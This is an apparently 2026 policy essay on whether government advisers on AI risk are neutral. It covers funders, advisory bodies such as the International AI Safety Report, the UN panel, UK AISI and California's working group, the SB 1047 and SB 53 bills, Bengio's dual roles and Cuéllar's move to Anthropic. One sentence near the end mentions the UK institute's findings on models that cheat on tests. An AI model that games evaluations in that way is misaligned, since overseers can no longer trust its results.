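The charge that funders shape advisers' conclusions is unsupported, at least for the people named here. Nobody has produced an altered report or identified an adviser who became worried after receiving a grant. Funders do shape which subjects get studied. Open Philanthropy gave RAND money specifically to examine risks from advanced AI, and RAND examined them. A legislator who hears a great deal about those risks should remember that somebody paid for that research and that research on the alternatives may have had no funding.

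It is plausible that recruitment selects for one outlook. The 2022 document shows that Horizon's founding donor hoped for applicants who shared its interests, and in surveys, AI safety researchers are far more worried than other AI experts. But Horizon's fellows include open sceptics, and nobody has compared the views of advisers in government with those of equally qualified people outside it. An anonymous survey of past fellows and rejected applicants would answer much of the question.

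**The charge that advisers conceal their aims holds for some funding and one draft proposal but is otherwise unsupported.** Horizon and Open Philanthropy both declined to give full figures, the government kept poor records of staff on loan, and Alstott tried to keep his proposal off the internet. These failures of disclosure are easy to correct. The more serious accusation is that advisers hide what they believe about AI, but Hogarth and Alstott had both stated their fears in public. The best reason to keep asking whether advisers hide their beliefs is that some people have quietly dropped the EA label.

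**The claim that the agenda draws attention away from present harms is plausible for governments, but not for public opinion.** Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress gives a technology one burst of attention and then moves on. If so, time spent on extinction leaves less for problems such as biased software. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, also thinks that talk of superintelligence gets too much attention, although it says it takes long-term risks seriously.

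Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The result doesn't fully answer Venkatasubramanian, because a legislature has limited time for hearings and can't take up a second concern as easily as a person can. Biden's order, which RAND heavily influenced, covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models, but Britain's institute later gave up its work on bias.

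**The charge that the agenda helps large companies is plausible for licensing, but the claim that this is the motive is unsupported.** Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could afford to comply with a licensing regime. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups, which don't build such models. OpenAI's chief executive wanted licences and Anthropic's co-founder didn't, so the companies that would supposedly benefit disagreed about whether they would. Which companies bear the burden depends largely on where a law sets its threshold. If Congress passes something like the MONITOR Act, economists could count how many new companies obtain approval and how long each waits.

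## Assigning neutrality to a body instead of a person

A government that worries about its advisers' beliefs can appoint people who disagree with one another instead of looking for people who have no beliefs. It can then rely on the body's membership, mandate and procedure to keep the advice balanced. Pielke prefers that committees do the brokering for much the same reason. An evaluator who worries about catastrophic AI risk could keep that view while serving on such a body, as long as another member thinks the danger is overblown.

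A panel's procedure can matter as much as its membership. Suppose a minister asks nine experts how likely a new model is to do serious harm after release. Three say 30%, three say 5% and three say 0.1%. The average is 11.7%, the median is 5%, and the highest figure all nine would accept as a minimum is 0.1%. Of the two ministers described earlier, one would hold a model back if the risk were above 10%, and the other if it were above 1%. If the panel reports the average, both hold the model back. If it reports the median, only the more cautious minister does, and if it reports the unanimous minimum, neither does. Whoever decides how to combine the opinions can therefore settle the outcome without having any opinion about AI. The panel can avoid most of this problem by reporting all three groups of estimates, with the reasons for each.

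Four bodies have tried to separate neutral advice from the views of the people who give it:

- The International AI Safety Report summarises research on advanced AI for governments. It grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026.
- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and issued a preliminary report in July 2026.
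- UK AISI tests models with its own staff, so any balance has to come from its remit and from civil service rules.
- The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models advised the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, in 2024 and 2025.

### Who appoints the members

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Britain, which hosted the summit, commissioned him, according to the UK government (2025). The rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let him choose the writers and gave him the final say on scope and wording. Countries that had attended the summit nominated an advisory panel, which could comment on drafts but not overrule him.

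The rules asked for experts "across a breadth of views" and left the chair to decide what that meant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists senior advisers including Thomas Dietterich, who had criticised AI Impacts' survey, and Arvind Narayanan, another well-known sceptic. Their inclusion is decent evidence of breadth, though that breadth depended on the chair's choices. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

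The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) divides the choice of members for the UN's AI panel between the Secretary-General, who runs an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly, which appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel. The United Nations reported that the Assembly approved the final list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

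The resolution calls for a balance of regions, sexes and levels of technological development, but it doesn't mention opinions about AI risk. A panel of forty people could therefore meet its criteria even if they all feared a catastrophe or all dismissed the idea. Governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States. Companies may also help to fund the panel if their contributions are public.

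In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that advise the president or a federal agency. It requires each group's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. It also requires safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members.

The Act doesn't say which points of view count, and federal courts disagree about whether a judge can decide. The Act does occasionally have an effect. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken it, partly because every member came from law enforcement. The government could release the commission's report only with a notice about the violation.

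President Trump's science council, which must give him a report on AI risk, has to comply with the Act. A critic could argue that a council with Mark Zuckerberg as a member and David Sacks as co-chair also needs a member who fears a catastrophe. The government could reply that the council advises on all of science and can't have a seat for every opinion about AI. The Act doesn't apply to groups made up entirely of federal employees, so it doesn't require a balance of views among the staff of the American testing centre.

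Even people who want balance may disagree about what it is. Giving worried and unworried experts equal numbers of seats would exaggerate the smaller group's support. Giving them seats in proportion to their numbers requires deciding whom to count, and the academics and AI safety researchers Field studied differed sharply on whether people overstate the danger. For a panel on AI risk, it may be enough for each serious position to have one member who can explain it well and object when a draft misrepresents it.

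### Whether the body may recommend anything

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel may recommend policies. The rules for the report's first edition required neutrality on policy, and the 2026 edition says it makes no specific policy recommendations. The General Assembly asked its panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

At a United Nations briefing in July 2026, a reporter asked the panel's co-chairs why it hadn't recommended an international body to examine AI models before release. Bengio, who co-chairs this panel too, replied that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that governments as far apart as Washington and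 Beijing could use the report because it prescribed nothing.

Another reporter objected that the IPCC had spent years describing the science of climate change and that this hadn't worked. Bengio answered that the UN had given the political work to a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This is a reasonable division of labour if the forum does that work. But the Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and can't make or enforce rules, so governments could easily receive excellent evidence and do nothing with it.

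In places the panel comes close to making recommendations anyway. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a "balanced approach" that combines binding laws with voluntary standards. A government that wants no binding AI laws would presumably disagree. The panel also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between companies, governments and scientists. This favours the UN, which created the panel. At the briefing, Ressa described the report in terms that most people would call policy advice. She said it was firm that regulators should deal with the systems behind online manipulation instead of policing individual posts.

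UK AISI separates testing from decisions. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) presented it to Parliament as a body that would inform regulation without determining it. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute would treat its evaluations as early warnings, not as judgments that a system is "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers would still decide whether to release their models. This keeps evaluators from setting the threshold for acceptable risk, but where the government has no power to delay a release, the company sets it instead. The institute's later guidance to companies on technical practices came closer to advice.

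Newsom had asked California's working group to help design guardrails, so it could hardly avoid giving advice. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), set out principles for legislators, including more public information about how companies manage risks, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. The report took no position on any particular bill. The group narrowed legislators' choices more than a pure broker would, but less than a bill's sponsor does.

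### How the body records disagreement

The 2024 rules let the chair decide if the international report's advisory panel couldn't agree, but dissenting members could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, had his dissent noted in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and feared readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also thought the lack of attention to human rights assessments was a significant omission.

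A note like that is useful to a minister because it identifies who objected and to what, so the minister can reread the report with the complaint in mind. But the rules gave this option to the countries' nominees and not to the writers, who may have known more about the disputed evidence.

Members of the UN panel instead declare broad agreement and add that nobody has to endorse every point. Readers can tell that some members disagreed with something, but not who or about what. Ressa described the report as the floor of the panel's concern and not the ceiling, because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. This is close to reporting the unanimous minimum in the example of the nine experts. A government that takes such a report for the members' best estimate will underestimate how worried some of them are. A sceptical member, meanwhile, might see the same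 text as the most concern they could endorse.

Oweke explains that the panel also had to write its own rules because governments couldn't agree on any. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states sets the procedure and approves the summaries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered an alternative plan, with an advisory council that could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds vote. Footnotes would leave the scientists' text intact. Letting the council change the wording might win more political support, but it would also invite the kind of haggling that Bengio wants to avoid.

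### Who controls publication

The International AI Safety Report's writers have full discretion over its content, although Britain's testing institute helps to run the secretariat and the Crown owns the copyright. The UN panel doesn't need the UN's approval for its findings, but the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from its scope, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons. Governments can keep an awkward subject out of a report by limiting its scope, without editing the text.

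The panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years and gets far more outside review. A minister who wants an answer by tomorrow morning still needs an evaluator, because both processes are too slow.

UK AISI publishes selected results and keeps details of its methods confidential so nobody can game the tests. As part of a government department, it has less control over publication than either international body. California's group released a draft in March 2025, took public comments and published the final version three months later.

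| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | UK AISI | California working group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | The chair picks the writers; countries nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | The institute recruits staff as civil servants | The governor picked the leads |
| Recommendations | None on policy | None, though some passages come close | Technical guidance; no regulatory decisions | Principles, but no position on any bill |
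| Dissent | Countries' nominees could add notes under the 2024 rules | A general statement that members needn't endorse every point | Internal, as for other civil servants | Public comments on a draft |
| Control of publication | The chair and writers | The panel | The institute, within a government department | The working group |

### California's two bills

California offers the closest thing to a comparison between advocacy and brokering. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which three advocacy groups sponsored, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have required more than the annual safety reports that Soares described. Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that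 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. The same day, he announced that three experts would help the state develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 the month before.

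Wiener tried again in early 2025 with SB 53, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the working group's final report, he added requirements that large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He said these additions followed the group's work. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto and said it built on the report he had commissioned.

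The order of events suggests that the group influenced the text of the law, though selectively. The group had favoured outside evaluation, and Wiener's July version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

Too much else changed to conclude that advocates failed and brokers succeeded. SB 53 requires much less of companies than the 2024 bill did. It contains no shutdown requirement and no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so Newsom might have signed something similar in 2024 without any report. Several large developers had meanwhile promised to publish safety plans, which made a legal duty to do so less of a burden for them. Congress had also considered blocking state AI laws and then rejected the idea, which may have made California more eager to act.

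Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. They could fairly say that the working group existed only because SB 1047 was introduced and then vetoed.

Newsom's reasons are also hard to determine. SB 53, like SB 1047, applies only to the largest models, so his main stated objection to the earlier bill should have applied to the later one too. Perhaps the report changed his mind. He may also have found it easier to sign a law he could credit to experts he had chosen. That would be evidence of political cover more than of brokering. Better evidence about brokering would come from comparing many states with similar bills, where only some of the states had set up expert groups. Even if brokering helps laws pass, that wouldn't show that the laws prevent accidents.

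### Bengio's two roles

Bengio chairs one body that may not recommend policies and co-chairs another, yet he is among the best-known campaigners on AI risk. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it. In August 2024, between two versions of the first international report, he publicly supported the bill SB 1047. A future lead of another supposedly neutral body opposed it.

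Pielke's complaint about Rajendra Pachauri, who advocated a treaty while chairing the IPCC, applies here too. At the UN briefing, Bengio replied that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the UN because scientists' voices matter there, while the panel keeps to the evidence. The 2026 international report also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views.

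This defence is stronger for the UN panel, where Bengio is one of 40 members and shares the chair, than for the international report, where the original rules gave him the final say. It also depends on the co-chairs separating what they say in that role from what they say as individuals. In the press release for the preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) quotes Ressa, as co-chair, calling the risks to societies, security and "our species" "too high". Whether a risk is too high is a value judgement, which the panel is supposed to leave to governments.

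No published evidence shows that Bengio slanted either report towards his own opinions, and both bodies might have lost a chair whom other scientists respect if they had banned campaigning. A lighter rule would let a chair speak about risks in general but not endorse particular bills while in post. The body could also send a member with different views to present the report alongside the chair.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

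Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, in January 2026, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). In August he left the trust and became the company's chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. He had started running a research centre at Stanford only the month before.

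Nothing published supports the suspicion that Cuéllar's appointment to the trust was a reward, though a reader could suspect it because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. He led the group with two other people, the public could comment on its draft, and he joined the trust some seven months after the final report. He said he took the job because democracies must set the terms for AI and there was "no more consequential place" to work on this than Anthropic. This doesn't answer the worry about incentives, because an adviser who might one day want such a job has a reason not to offend the companies that offer them.

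Disclosure can't solve this, since nobody can declare a job they haven't yet received. A government could instead ask advisers not to take roles with companies affected by their advice for a fixed period. A one-year rule running from the final report would have delayed Cuéllar's seat on the trust, but not his job at the company, which began almost 14 months after the report. A two-year rule would have delayed both. It would also deter some of the experts a government most wants, particularly if the work is part-time and unpaid.

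### CAISSI since the middle of 2026

After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall took over the American testing centre. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his departure in July. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head, so the director of its parent institute was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, that the centre had an informal reporting line to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

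Critics fear that the White House could now alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. The UK AI Security Institute offers some support for this view. It advertises its backing from the Prime Minister's office alongside a budget of £66 million a year, and few people regard that backing as proof of political interference.

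The British institute still publishes unwelcome results, such as its findings on models that cheat. As long as the American centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether anyone has altered its findings, though no evidence has emerged that anyone has. An informal reporting line makes checking even harder, because there may be no record of who asked for what.

The centre also has little legal protection. Reich recalled that Congress had never authorised or funded the original institute, which ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. When one administration creates a body, the next can redirect it without a vote. Congress could give the centre a director with a fixed term and require it to publish each evaluation within, say, 60 days. If security or a company's secrets prevented this, the director could explain the delay to a congressional committee in private.
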